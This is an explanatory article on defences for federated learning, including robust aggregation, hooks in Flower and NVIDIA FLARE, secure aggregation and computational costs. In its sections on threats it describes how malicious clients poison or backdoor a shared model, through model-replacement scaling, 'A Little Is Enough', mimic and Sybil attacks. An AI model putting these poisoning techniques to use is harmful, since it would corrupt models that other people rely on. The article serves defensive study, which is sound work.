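# Plug-and-play defences for federated learning

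## How federated learning works and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Many phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a coordinating server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their motivating examples were the photos people take and the text they type on their phones, which can include passwords. Google now uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

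In federated learning, the server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client did its share of the work honestly. A plug-and-play defence is a module that the operator adds at one point in the system, without changing the rest, to limit the harm a dishonest client can do.

### One training round

The server keeps the global model, which is a list of d numbers called parameters. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, d can be about 200,000; for large models it is in the billions.

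A round begins when the server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, computes which way to shift the parameters to reduce the error on that batch, shifts them slightly, and repeats for one or more passes through its data. It then subtracts the model it received from its trained model and returns the difference, called its update. In some systems, clients return the trained model instead, which carries the same information. The server combines the n updates using an aggregation rule, adds the result to the global model, and starts the next round.

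The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, a weighted average. If client i trained on sᵢ examples and sent the update uᵢ, the new global model is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where wₜ is the model at the start of round t. A client with 600 examples counts three times as much as a client with 200. Experiments on attacks often drop the weights and count every client equally.

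Clients make several passes before reporting because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed phones that upload at 1 MB per second or less and take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. Longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with reporting after every gradient step. The shared starting point matters too. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit recognisers produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but a better model than either when they had started from the same parameters.

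### What one client can do to an average

Suppose five clients each send a value for a single parameter. If all five are honest, they send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and both the average and the median (the middle value) are 1.0. If the client that would have sent 0.8 sends 100 instead, the average rises to 20.84, but the median rises only to 1.1. If that client sends a million, the average exceeds 200,000 and the median is still 1.1.

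Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can make any weighted average equal any value it chooses, provided it knows what the others sent. To make the average −3 in the example, the fifth client multiplies −3 by five, subtracts the others' total of 4.2, and sends −19.2. The same method works in all d coordinates at once. The proof covers every rule that gives each client a fixed non-zero weight, so adjusting the weights does not prevent the attack.

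Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something harder to drag. Three of them come up throughout the literature:

- The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of the clients' values separately for each of the d parameters.
- The **trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter: it discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both of these rules.
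- **Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one client's whole update. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients to be tolerated, and outputs the update with the lowest score.

Applied to the five numbers, with one value trimmed at each end and f = 1, they give:

| Fifth client sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
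|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 20.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| −19.2 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(Krum has ties in every row here; the client with the lowest number wins them.)

Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours because two malicious clients could defeat a server that chose the update closest to all the others. One would send a far-off vector that pulls the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates, and the other would send that centre and be chosen. Krum's guarantee holds only when 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total number of clients, so with 20 clients it tolerates at most eight malicious ones.

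Practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m best-scoring updates, whereas Krum keeps only one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. It measures a rule by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates to the spread of the honest updates (their mean squared distance from their own average). With f malicious clients out of n, no rule can bring that ratio below f / (n − 2f), which is one third for four malicious clients out of 20. The unavoidable error therefore grows with the disagreement among honest clients, which is large in federated learning.

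### Honest clients that look like attackers

Heterogeneity means that clients hold different kinds of data. Some people type in Portuguese, some mostly photograph dogs, and some hospitals see many more children than others. Honest clients therefore pull the global model in different directions, and an honest client with rare data sends an update far from the rest, which a robust rule treats as suspicious.

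Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a small example in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Of 21 honest clients, eleven hold the value −1 and ten hold +1, so the true average is about −0.05. Both the median and Krum return −1, the same result as if the ten clients holding +1 had not taken part.

The same thing happens in real training, where a robust rule can lose a lot of accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 20 clients, none of them malicious, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mix of digits, the plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 98.0% and the median 97.7%. When the clients' data differed, the average stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, because those models had learned only the most common digits.

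Heterogeneous data also makes some attacks harder to detect. In the *mimic* attack, from the same paper, malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client, so that its data counts several times. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original. With five such clients among 25 and heterogeneous data, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, but was 92.7% with undefended averaging.

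To study this in a controlled way, researchers split a standard dataset among simulated clients and choose how unequal the split is. They usually draw each client's mix of classes, say 70% cats, 20% trucks and 10% frogs, from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. The parameter α controls the skew. As α grows, all clients approach the same mix, and as it shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) tested FedAvg over a range of α values on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. With five clients taking part in each round, accuracy fell to around 35% on highly skewed splits, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled data.

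Many experiments now use α = 0.5. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it as the case of severe heterogeneity, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, uses it for its unequal split. The test is still fairly narrow, because the Dirichlet split changes which classes a client holds but not the images themselves. It does not imitate a hospital with an older scanner, for example. Zhang and colleagues note that research has neglected differences in the features and quality of clients' data.

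### Three dangers

In **untargeted poisoning**, malicious clients try to make the global model worse at everything. They can corrupt their training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train as instructed, or they can tamper with the update directly. In sign flipping, a crude form of tampering, the client multiplies its honest update by a negative number before sending it. A subtler attack, A Little Is Enough, shifts each parameter by a limited number of standard deviations, so that the malicious value stays within the range that honest clients produce. This range is wider when clients are more heterogeneous.

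A **backdoor** makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when a chosen trigger appears in the input, but leaves it working normally otherwise. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of an image, from semantic ones, such as the car in the picture being green. Semantic triggers are worse in one respect, because the model can fail without anyone altering the input. To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains on ordinary and triggered examples together, keeping the error low on both.

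One client's update normally has little effect on the average. The model-replacement attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) scales the malicious update up, in the simplest case by the number of clients, n, which cancels the division by n. The idea is the same as the million-sized number in the example above, but the size is chosen more carefully. The attacker also wants the backdoor to persist for several rounds after the attack ends, since a compromised phone may be sampled only once.

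The remaining danger, **failure on altered inputs**, does not require a malicious client. It occurs after training, when the finished model is given data unlike its training data. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) deals with common corruptions: noise, blur, bad weather, faulty sensors and compression artefacts. Adversarial inputs are instead altered deliberately, with small changes computed to make the model err. Unlike backdoor triggers, they exploit a weakness the model already has rather than one the attacker planted during training.

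The word "robustness" is used for both problems, which causes a lot of confusion. Taking the median of updates from a hundred honest clients can still produce a model that fails in fog if all of them trained on sharp daytime photographs. The usual remedy is robust training, in which the model learns from altered examples, but this does little to stop a client from sending a malicious update.

### What the attacker knows and controls

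Theoretical work mostly assumes a Byzantine client, one that may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume that these clients know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates and coordinate with one another. They also assume that the server is reliable and that malicious clients are a minority. Fenaux and colleagues specify that the attacker reads every honest update in a round before sending its own. Like cryptographers, they justify this by arguing that a defence which holds against an attacker with full information should hold against any weaker one.

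Even a weak attacker can use sign flipping, which requires no knowledge of other clients. Other attacks require access to the honest updates, and a few require knowledge of the defence. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), also counts dishonest servers and eavesdroppers as attackers, who usually aim to recover private data. Secure aggregation addresses that concern by using cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the updates, but this interferes with any defence that has to inspect updates individually.

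There is more disagreement about how many clients an attacker can plausibly control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that attack papers often assume up to 25% malicious clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. They argue that 0.1% or less is more realistic in systems of that size, and conclude that even the plain average is then highly robust. But in their own tests on a handwriting task, manipulated updates from just 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, although spoiled training data on 0.1% of clients lowered it only to 81.4%. Their estimate also assumes that the attacker must break into real phones, whereas in a Sybil attack one attacker creates many fake clients.

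When the participants are a few dozen hospitals or banks, one bad participant is already several per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation of updates unlikely in this setting, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They did not test this judgement about institutions in their experiments.

### How researchers measure the damage

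**Test accuracy** is the share of ordinary, unaltered test examples that the global model classifies correctly. Papers also call it clean or benign accuracy, and some report test error, which is 100% minus the accuracy. It is the natural way to measure the damage from untargeted poisoning and how much a defence lowers accuracy when nobody attacks.

Accuracy alone is nearly useless for detecting backdoors, so researchers also measure the **attack success rate**, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the digit recogniser's accuracy on heterogeneous data, averaged across defences, was 93.7% with no attack. Under BadNets, a simple backdoor that stamps a pattern on training images, accuracy was 94.1% and the attack success rate was 89.8%. An operator watching only accuracy would have missed the attack. The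 baseline success rate is not always zero, because the triggered test images may include some that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a clean model would then score about 10%.

**Robust accuracy** is the share of correct answers on corrupted or adversarial inputs. It depends heavily on how and how severely the inputs were altered, so robust accuracies are comparable only if the test inputs were altered in the same way.

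## What makes a defence plug-and-play

The makers of federated-learning software promise that operators can add modules without changing the rest of the system. *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022), the paper on NVIDIA's open-source framework, presents filters that protect data "without having to alter the training algorithms". *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that adds attacks and defences to the FedML library without changing its existing training procedures.

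Most defences meet this standard only in part, so it is more useful as a set of questions:

- Can the clients keep their training code, and can the model keep its architecture?
- Do the messages between clients and server keep their format, and does the existing aggregation rule stay in place?
- What else does the module need? It may require clean data on the server, the value of f, sight of individual updates, or a memory of past rounds.
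- Does the global model stay as accurate when nobody attacks?

The questions above do not cover whether a defence works, and a module can be very easy to install yet stop no attacks. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) lists three aims for a defence: fidelity (accuracy on ordinary inputs), robustness and efficiency. Only fidelity appears in the list above.

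Whether a defence requires changes to the training code matters most in practice, because the operator controls the server but not the clients. To change the clients, the operator must ship new software to every phone or persuade every hospital in a consortium to install it, and a malicious client can ignore the change.

### Where a module can attach

The pseudocode below shows one training round, followed by the use of the finished model, with five points where a module can attach.

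```
one round, starting from global model w:
    pick n clients and send them w
    each client i:
        uᵢ = train(w, private data) − w      # HOOK 1: client training
        return uᵢ and its example count sᵢ
    u₁ … uₙ = before(u₁ … uₙ)                # HOOK 2: before aggregation
    v = combine(u₁ … uₙ, s₁ … sₙ)            # HOOK 3: during aggregation
    w = after(w + v)                         # HOOK 4: after aggregation

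after training, for each input x:
    answer = predict(w, check(x))            # HOOK 5: inference
```

With no defence installed, `before`, `after` and `check` return whatever they receive, and `combine` is the weighted average.

Hooks 2 to 4 follow FedSecurity, where the server calls three functions in turn. Each function checks whether the operator has enabled a defence for that stage, and if not, it carries on as usual. The operator chooses the defence by name in a short configuration file. To add a new defence, a developer writes a class with up to three methods, one for each stage the defence uses.

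The three server-side stages differ in how many vectors they take and return. A before-aggregation module takes n updates and returns a list of updates, which the existing rule then combines. A module that acts during aggregation takes n updates and returns one vector, so it replaces the rule. An after-aggregation module takes one model and returns one model. CRFL, for example, limits the size of the global model's parameter vector and adds random noise to it before the server sends the model out again.

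*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences by how they process updates, what the server has to know, and when and where they act. It divides the last category into four phases: local training, pre-aggregation, post-aggregation and post-training. Most of the defences it classifies run on the server before aggregation. But the scheme has no phase for aggregation itself, so Krum and the trimmed mean fall under pre-aggregation, although each produces a single vector and can replace the average. FedSecurity also files Krum under before-aggregation. That works in code because Krum can return a list containing only the update it selects, and the average of one update is that update.

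Sources categorise some defences differently. FedSecurity classes weak DP, which adds a little random noise, as a before-aggregation defence, while *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, describes it as adding noise to the global model after aggregation. An operator therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether a defence keeps the averaging step. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library, makes the distinction clearer by keeping pre-aggregators and aggregators as separate objects, so a user can put a mixing step called NNM before MultiKrum or any other rule.

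Modules at hook 1 change how the clients train. Ditto, for instance, adds a term to the training objective that controls how far an honest client's own model may stray from a possibly poisoned global model. *SPFL* (2023) argues that client-side defences are more reliable because they protect each client without requiring it to trust the server or the other clients. They can also help when poisoned examples are scattered through honest clients' data. In that case, comparing updates doesn't help, because most carry the same flaw and none stands out. *ProtegoFed* (2026) objects that Krum, FLTrust and similar defences deal only with deliberately malicious clients. However, every module at hook 1 fails the first test.

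Two kinds of defence work after training. FedRecover rebuilds a clean global model from the updates that the server saved during training. Other methods act at hook 5, on the inputs, and try to recognise those that carry a backdoor trigger. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) warns that such detectors need a lot of computation, which makes them a poor fit for clients with limited resources. This is a problem in federated learning because the clients often run the finished model.

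Ensemble FL does not fit neatly at any single hook. Khan and colleagues describe a method that builds every possible combination of k clients' models and outputs the label that most of the combined models predict. With 20 clients and k = 10, there are 184,756 combinations. The operator also has to run a collection of models instead of the one that the original system produced.

### Hooks in Flower and NVIDIA FLARE

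Current frameworks provide most of these hooks, though under different names and with some restrictions.

In the open-source framework Flower, a "strategy" is the object that runs the server's side of training. According to Flower's documentation, each round starts with the method `configure_train`, which selects clients and writes their messages. The clients then train, and `aggregate_train` receives their replies and returns the new global parameters. A developer can take the built-in FedAvg strategy and override only `aggregate_train`. The new version can drop some replies or scale down their updates, then pass the result to the original method, which makes it a before-aggregation module. It can also replace the average with a median. A defence can exclude a suspect client from later rounds in `configure_train`, since a client takes part only if that method writes a message for it.

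After each round, Flower can also call `evaluate_fn`, which tests the new global model on data the server holds. It returns only measurements, so a defence can use it to flag a problem with the model but not to repair it. A module that changes the model after aggregation belongs at the end of `aggregate_train`.

According to Flower's *Use strategies*, the built-in strategies expect each training reply to hold one set of model arrays and one set of metrics, and anything more requires an extended or entirely new strategy. A defence such as Cronus would not fit this format, because its clients send only soft labels (the probabilities their models assign to each class) instead of parameters.

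According to the same page, Flower by default weights each update by the number of examples the client reports, and a dishonest client can report ten million. A module that shortens long updates therefore has to cap the weights as well. Otherwise, that client could dominate the average with an update of ordinary length.

Flower offers client-side "mods", functions that wrap the client's program and can change its incoming and outgoing messages. Flower's *Use Built-in Mods*, which still describes mods as a preview feature, explains that outgoing messages pass through them in the reverse of their listed order. To clip an update and then encrypt it, the developer must therefore list the encryption mod first. Mods leave the training function unchanged, but a malicious client can remove them because they run on its machine.

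NVIDIA's *Data Privacy Protection* lists four points where NVIDIA FLARE has filters: when a task leaves the server, when it reaches the client, when the result leaves the client, and when the result reaches the server. According to NVIDIA's *Filters*, a filter takes one message and returns one message, and it can also block the message. A filter can therefore clip an update or reject one that contains invalid numbers, but it can't compute a median or run Krum, because both compare several updates and a filter handles only one message at a time.

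A module that compares clients has to go into FLARE's aggregator slot. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.recipe.fedavg* (2025) shows that the default FedAvg adds each update to a running average as soon as it arrives, so memory use does not grow with the number of clients. A module that compares clients has to keep all n updates until the last one arrives, which takes 100 GB for a 5 GB model and 20 clients. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a way to save memory by writing incoming updates to disk during FedAvg.

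If an operator supplies an aggregator of the wrong class, FLARE logs a warning and uses its built-in weighted average instead. Training then continues as normal, but without the defence. After installing a module, an operator should send one absurd update through the system and check that the module reacts.

### What a module needs besides a hook

Two defences can attach at the same hook and make very different demands.

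Some defences need clean data on the server. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives each client a trust score based on how closely the direction of the client's update matches that of its own. Sageflow uses server data to measure the loss of each client's model. Zhang and colleagues note that some aggregation schemes assume this data follows the same distribution as the training data. This is a strong assumption for federated learning, which exists because the server may not see the clients' data. A hospital consortium might be able to assemble a few hundred shareable scans, but the operator of a keyboard app has no obvious source of representative private messages. If the server's sample leaves out a rare kind of data, honest clients who hold that data will tend to get low scores.

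FedSecurity's sample configuration for Krum specifies f, the number of malicious clients. No operator knows this number, and guessing too low can let malicious updates distort the result. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100 and 100, and the operator has set the trimmed mean to discard one value at each end. The average of the remaining values, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, is about 34. Guessing too high discards honest updates in every round. The median doesn't require the operator to guess, because it has no setting for the number of malicious clients.

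Some defences need a record of past rounds. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and treats clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction as malicious. The trimmed mean uses only the current round, FLDetector needs the last few, and FedRecover needs every round of the original training. Khan and colleagues point out that needing this history rules out cross-device systems, which have thousands to billions of phones or other small devices, because the server picks a tiny fraction of them each round and a given phone may not return for weeks. History is much easier to collect in cross-silo systems, where up to about a hundred organisations all take part in every round. Even there, the server has to know which client sent each update. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* assumes that clients submit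 anonymously, which makes a per-client history impossible.

Nearly every server-side defence needs **access to individual updates**, and many papers take it for granted. Such access conflicts directly with secure aggregation, as explained below.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Attacks are rare in most systems, so a defence that lowers accuracy does so in almost every round without any benefit. Han and colleagues measured this loss by having ten honest clients train an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, with the data split unequally among them (α = 0.5). They tested MultiKrum, which averaged five of the ten models; FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another; and RFA, which replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The defences tended to lower accuracy, and RFA lowered it most.

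Han and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are impractical for this reason, and they want a defence that switches on only after it detects an attack. That conclusion is too broad to rest on three defences, and other evidence on RFA is more favourable. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019), which proposed RFA, found it competitive with plain averaging in one vision and one language task when few updates were corrupt. The size of the loss also depends on the clients' data, as the digit recogniser from Karimireddy and colleagues showed. An operator therefore has to measure the loss on the system's own data, with the module on and off.

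A defence can also pass the architecture test and still fail on some models. Modules that work on lists of numbers accept updates from any network, so the model doesn't have to change. But when Han and colleagues tested other models, with one client sending random parameters, MultiKrum failed on a recurrent network learning Shakespeare's text and FoolsGold failed on a network learning handwriting. They attribute this to both defences discarding or shrinking updates that the model needed in its first few rounds, after which accuracy stopped improving.

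### The tests applied

The table applies the tests to seven defences. Norm clipping, the only one not yet described, shortens any update that exceeds a length limit.

| Defence | Attaches | What it changes | What it needs | Works if the server sees only the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Before aggregation | Only the over-long updates | A length limit; individual updates | No |
| MultiKrum | Before or during aggregation | The average covers only m updates | f and m; individual updates | No |
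| FLTrust | Before aggregation | The weights in the average | Clean server data; individual updates | No |
| FLDetector | Before aggregation | The set of clients; training restarts after a detection | Past rounds; identifiable clients; individual updates | No |
| RFA | During aggregation | Replaces the average | Individual updates, or several averages per round | Yes, with changes to the clients |
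| CRFL | After aggregation | The finished global model | A size limit and a noise level | Yes |
| Ditto | Client training | The clients' training code | Clients willing to run it | Yes |

Norm clipping and CRFL come closest to the plug-and-play ideal. FLTrust runs entirely on the server and requires no changes to the clients, but it needs clean data, which rules it out for many of the systems that could benefit from it. FLDetector also runs only on the server, but when it finds a malicious client, the server stops training, removes the client and starts training again, which is a large intervention for a defence attached at one point.

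### Secure aggregation hides what most modules inspect

Clients' updates leak information about their training data, even though the data stays on the clients. FedSecurity includes several attacks that reconstruct training examples from these updates. Secure aggregation is the standard way to limit this leakage, because it reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

One common method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 0.9, 1.0 and 100. A and B agree on the random number 37, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C agree on −12, which A adds and C subtracts, and B and C agree on 55, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives:

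- from A: 0.9 + 37 − 12 = 25.9
- from B: 1.0 − 37 + 55 = 19.0
- from C: 100 + 12 − 55 = 57.0

The total is 101.9, which equals the sum of the true values. The server can detect that an average of 34 is strange, but it cannot identify C as the source. Real protocols do this for all d parameters, use arithmetic that makes every masked value look completely random, and add steps for clients that drop out partway through. Homomorphic encryption is an alternative that lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

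In the pseudocode, hook 2 now receives only noise, and hook 3 can only add. This limit is mathematical, so better programming will not remove it. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have the same sum as 0, 0 and 3, but the medians are 1.0 and 0, so the median cannot be computed from the sum. *SPFL* notes that clipping and detection work only on unencrypted updates, and that many robust aggregation rules do not work with private aggregation at all. Modules on the clients and modules that act on the combined model still run.

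An operator can give up secure aggregation, which may be acceptable among a few hospitals that trust the coordinator. Several methods keep both protections, but they all change the clients' software, so none is fully plug-and-play.

**Proofs of bounded norm.** The client sends its hidden update with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update's length is at most C and reveals nothing else about it. Each client's contribution to an equally weighted average of n clients then has length at most C/n, which rules out the million-sized updates. A malicious update of normal length still passes, and the server still cannot compare clients. In the straightforward version, every round requires each client to compute a proof covering all d parameters and the server to check n proofs.

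Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA so that the server can find the geometric median from a fixed number of ordinary secure averages. The server sends the clients a starting guess. Each client weights its update by one divided by its distance from the guess, and the weighted average of the updates becomes the next guess. If five clients have updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100, and the server starts from their average of 20.84, the next three guesses are about 6.9, 2.6 and 1.4, approaching the median of 1.1. Each step requires another secure exchange of d numbers with every client. The method also relies on the clients to compute their weights honestly. A client with corrupted training data and intact software will do so, but a Byzantine client can enter a million into any of these sums.

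**Encrypted similarity scores.** Xu, Gao and colleagues, in *Dual Defense*, combine homomorphic encryption with a filter, in a system called DDFed. They reject earlier solutions that split the work between two servers, because these protect privacy only as long as the servers do not collude. In DDFed the clients hold the decryption key and the server does not. A round runs as follows:

1. Each client trains, scales its model's parameters to length one and encrypts them.
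2. The server computes the similarity between the last layer of each client's model and that of the previous global model. Both stay encrypted, and so does the resulting score.
3. The clients decrypt the scores and vote on which of them look benign.
4. The server combines the encrypted models that win a majority, and the clients decrypt the result.

Clients could learn something about one another from exact scores, so the server adds random noise to the similarity computation. The whole procedure adds about two seconds to a ten-second round.

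DDFed needs no additional server, but clients must encrypt, decrypt and vote, which requires substantial changes to their training code. The shared key is also a weak point, because a single client that passes it to the server exposes every client's updates. Xu and colleagues tested DDFed on small images of digits and clothing, and a model with billions of parameters would have far more to encrypt.

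## What a defence costs and who pays

The argument for light defences is mainly about who does the extra work. A module on the server uses the operator's machines, whereas robust training uses the batteries and processors of every client. The argument mostly holds for small and medium-sized models. But some server-side modules indirectly add to the clients' workload, and large models can strain even a well-equipped server.

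A defence can add to six kinds of cost:

| Cost | Who pays | A defence that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Client computation | Device owners or member organisations | Robust training |
| Client memory and energy | Device owners or member organisations | Ditto, which trains a second model on each client |
| Server computation | The operator | Krum, which compares every pair of updates |
| Server memory | The operator | Any rule that needs all n updates at once |
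| Communication | Both sides | RFA under secure aggregation, which repeats the exchange several times a round |
| Engineering | The operator, plus every member of a consortium if the client software changes | DDFed, which adds encryption and voting |

### What the clients pay

*A Framework for Energy and Carbon Footprint Analysis* (2021) models the energy of a training round as the sum of local training, averaging on the server and communication. The training energy of each active device is its power draw multiplied by the number of batches and the time per batch. The server's energy depends on how long averaging takes. Replacing the average with a robust rule changes only the server's part, while a training procedure that needs more computation raises the energy use of every active device.

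In *Green Federated Learning*, Yousefpour, Guo and colleagues (2023) estimated the sources of carbon emissions in a real system. They trained a next-word predictor on phones through Meta's production platform and logged computing and transfer times. Computation on the phones caused 46–50% of the emissions, uploads 27–29%, downloads 22–24%, and the server only 1–2%. They saw no evidence that a more demanding optimiser on the server significantly affected emissions. These figures cover one fairly small language model, and the server used no robust aggregation rule.

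These figures are still good enough for rough estimates. A defence that increased the server's entire workload tenfold would raise total emissions by 9–18%. Doubling the phones' computation would add 46–50%. A version of RFA that exchanged updates three times per round would roughly double the total, because communication accounts for about half of it.

Phones also have limited time and memory for training. Meta's platform drops any phone that takes longer than four minutes, so a defence that doubles training time excludes every phone that used to take more than two. The owners of slower phones then have less influence on the model. Yousefpour and colleagues used plain gradient descent on the phones partly to save memory, because the more sophisticated Adam optimiser has to store additional values for the parameters.

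A server-side defence can also make clients do more work without changing their software. Yousefpour and colleagues found that emissions closely track the training time multiplied by the number of phones training at once. If a filter slows learning so that training needs 20% more rounds, the clients do about 20% more work. Zhang and colleagues found that strict filtering made some defences converge slowly on heterogeneous data, so they had to lower the learning rate for those defences. Krum wastes an extreme amount of client work, because the server uses only one update even when 100 clients train and upload.

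### Server computation

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists how the computation required by common aggregation rules grows with the number of clients, n, and the number of parameters, d. O(dn) means that the computation grows in proportion to d times n, and O(dn²) means that doubling the number of clients quadruples it.

The example below uses 100 clients and ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters. Its operation counts are rough estimates derived from the growth rates.

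| Rule | Growth | Operations per round |
|---|---|---|
| Average | O(dn) | 1.1 billion |
| Median | O(dn) | A few billion |
| Trimmed mean | O(dn log n) | 7 billion |
| Krum, MultiKrum | O(dn²) | 160 billion |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | O(dn²) | 250 billion |
| Minimum-diameter averaging, f = 20 | O(dn² + C(n, f)·n²) | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Averaging 100 updates means adding 100 numbers for each parameter. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and 100 updates form 4,950 pairs. For each pair, the server subtracts, squares and adds once per parameter. With 11 million parameters, that is 4,950 × 3 × 11 million, or about 163 billion operations. Nearest-neighbour mixing, a pre-aggregation step that averages each update with those closest to it, needs the same distances and then 100 separate averages. The existing aggregation rule still has to run afterwards.

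Minimum-diameter averaging averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. To find them, it searches the C(n, f) ways to leave out f updates. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, there are 2,380 ways, which a computer can easily check. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰, and a computer performing a trillion operations per second would need about 170,000 years for one round.

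The clients' own training is a baseline for comparing the other rows. Suppose each client trains on 500 images, five times each. For each image, the network uses every parameter at least once, in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the corrections takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to at least six per parameter per image. Each client therefore performs at least 165 billion operations, and all 100 clients together perform at least 16.5 trillion. The true figures are higher because this kind of network applies most parameters at many positions in the image.

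Krum's distance calculations therefore take, in total, about as much computation as the minimum one client could use for its training. A server that performs a trillion operations per second finishes them in under a fifth of a second. Krum's work grows with n² and the clients' total only with n, but Krum's work would not equal that total until at least 10,000 clients took part in each round.

Zhang and colleagues timed their 17 defences while training a small digit recogniser. Most of the rules based on robust statistics, including Krum, MultiKrum, the median and RFA, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. But Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, measured averaging at under 0.01 seconds for 100 clients and a somewhat larger network, and 53 times that is about half a second.

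A few server-side defences are very slow. In the same tests by Zhang and colleagues, FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as averaging, and DeepSight took 1.71 million times as long. DeepSight analyses several features of each client's model and tests it on up to 20,000 random inputs. Even if averaging took only a millisecond, DeepSight would need 28 minutes per round.

### Server memory and large models

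One ResNet-18 update takes 44 MB at four bytes per parameter, so 100 updates take 4.4 GB, which a single server can easily hold. Nearest-neighbour mixing produces 100 new vectors and needs another 4.4 GB if the server keeps them all. The plain average needs only 44 MB for its running total.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, one update takes 28 GB and 100 updates take 2.8 TB. Storing each parameter in two bytes instead of four halves both figures. The server can also keep the updates on disk and process a block of parameters at a time. This gives exactly the same median, because the median is computed separately for each parameter. It also works for Krum, since squared distances add up across blocks. But reading 2.8 TB from disk at 5 GB per second takes more than nine minutes, while the distance calculations take under two minutes at a trillion operations per second.

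Clients are worse off. At the upload speed of 1 MB per second that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, a ResNet-18 update takes 44 seconds to upload and a seven-billion-parameter update takes almost eight hours. Few phones could hold the larger model in memory, let alone train it.

Partial fine-tuning avoids much of this by freezing most of the model. One common form adds adapters, small sets of new parameters, and trains only those. Take a model with 32 layers, each containing square matrices 4,096 numbers wide. A low-rank adapter represents the change to one such matrix as the product of two thin matrices. If they are eight numbers wide, the adapter has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters. Adapting two matrices in every layer gives 4.2 million parameters in total, fewer than ResNet-18 has. The costs for 100 clients then compare as follows:

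| What the clients train | One update | All 100 updates | Upload at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44 MB | 4.4 GB | 44 seconds |
| All 7 billion parameters | 28 GB | 2.8 TB | 7.8 hours |
| Adapters with 4.2 million parameters | 17 MB | 1.7 GB | 17 seconds |

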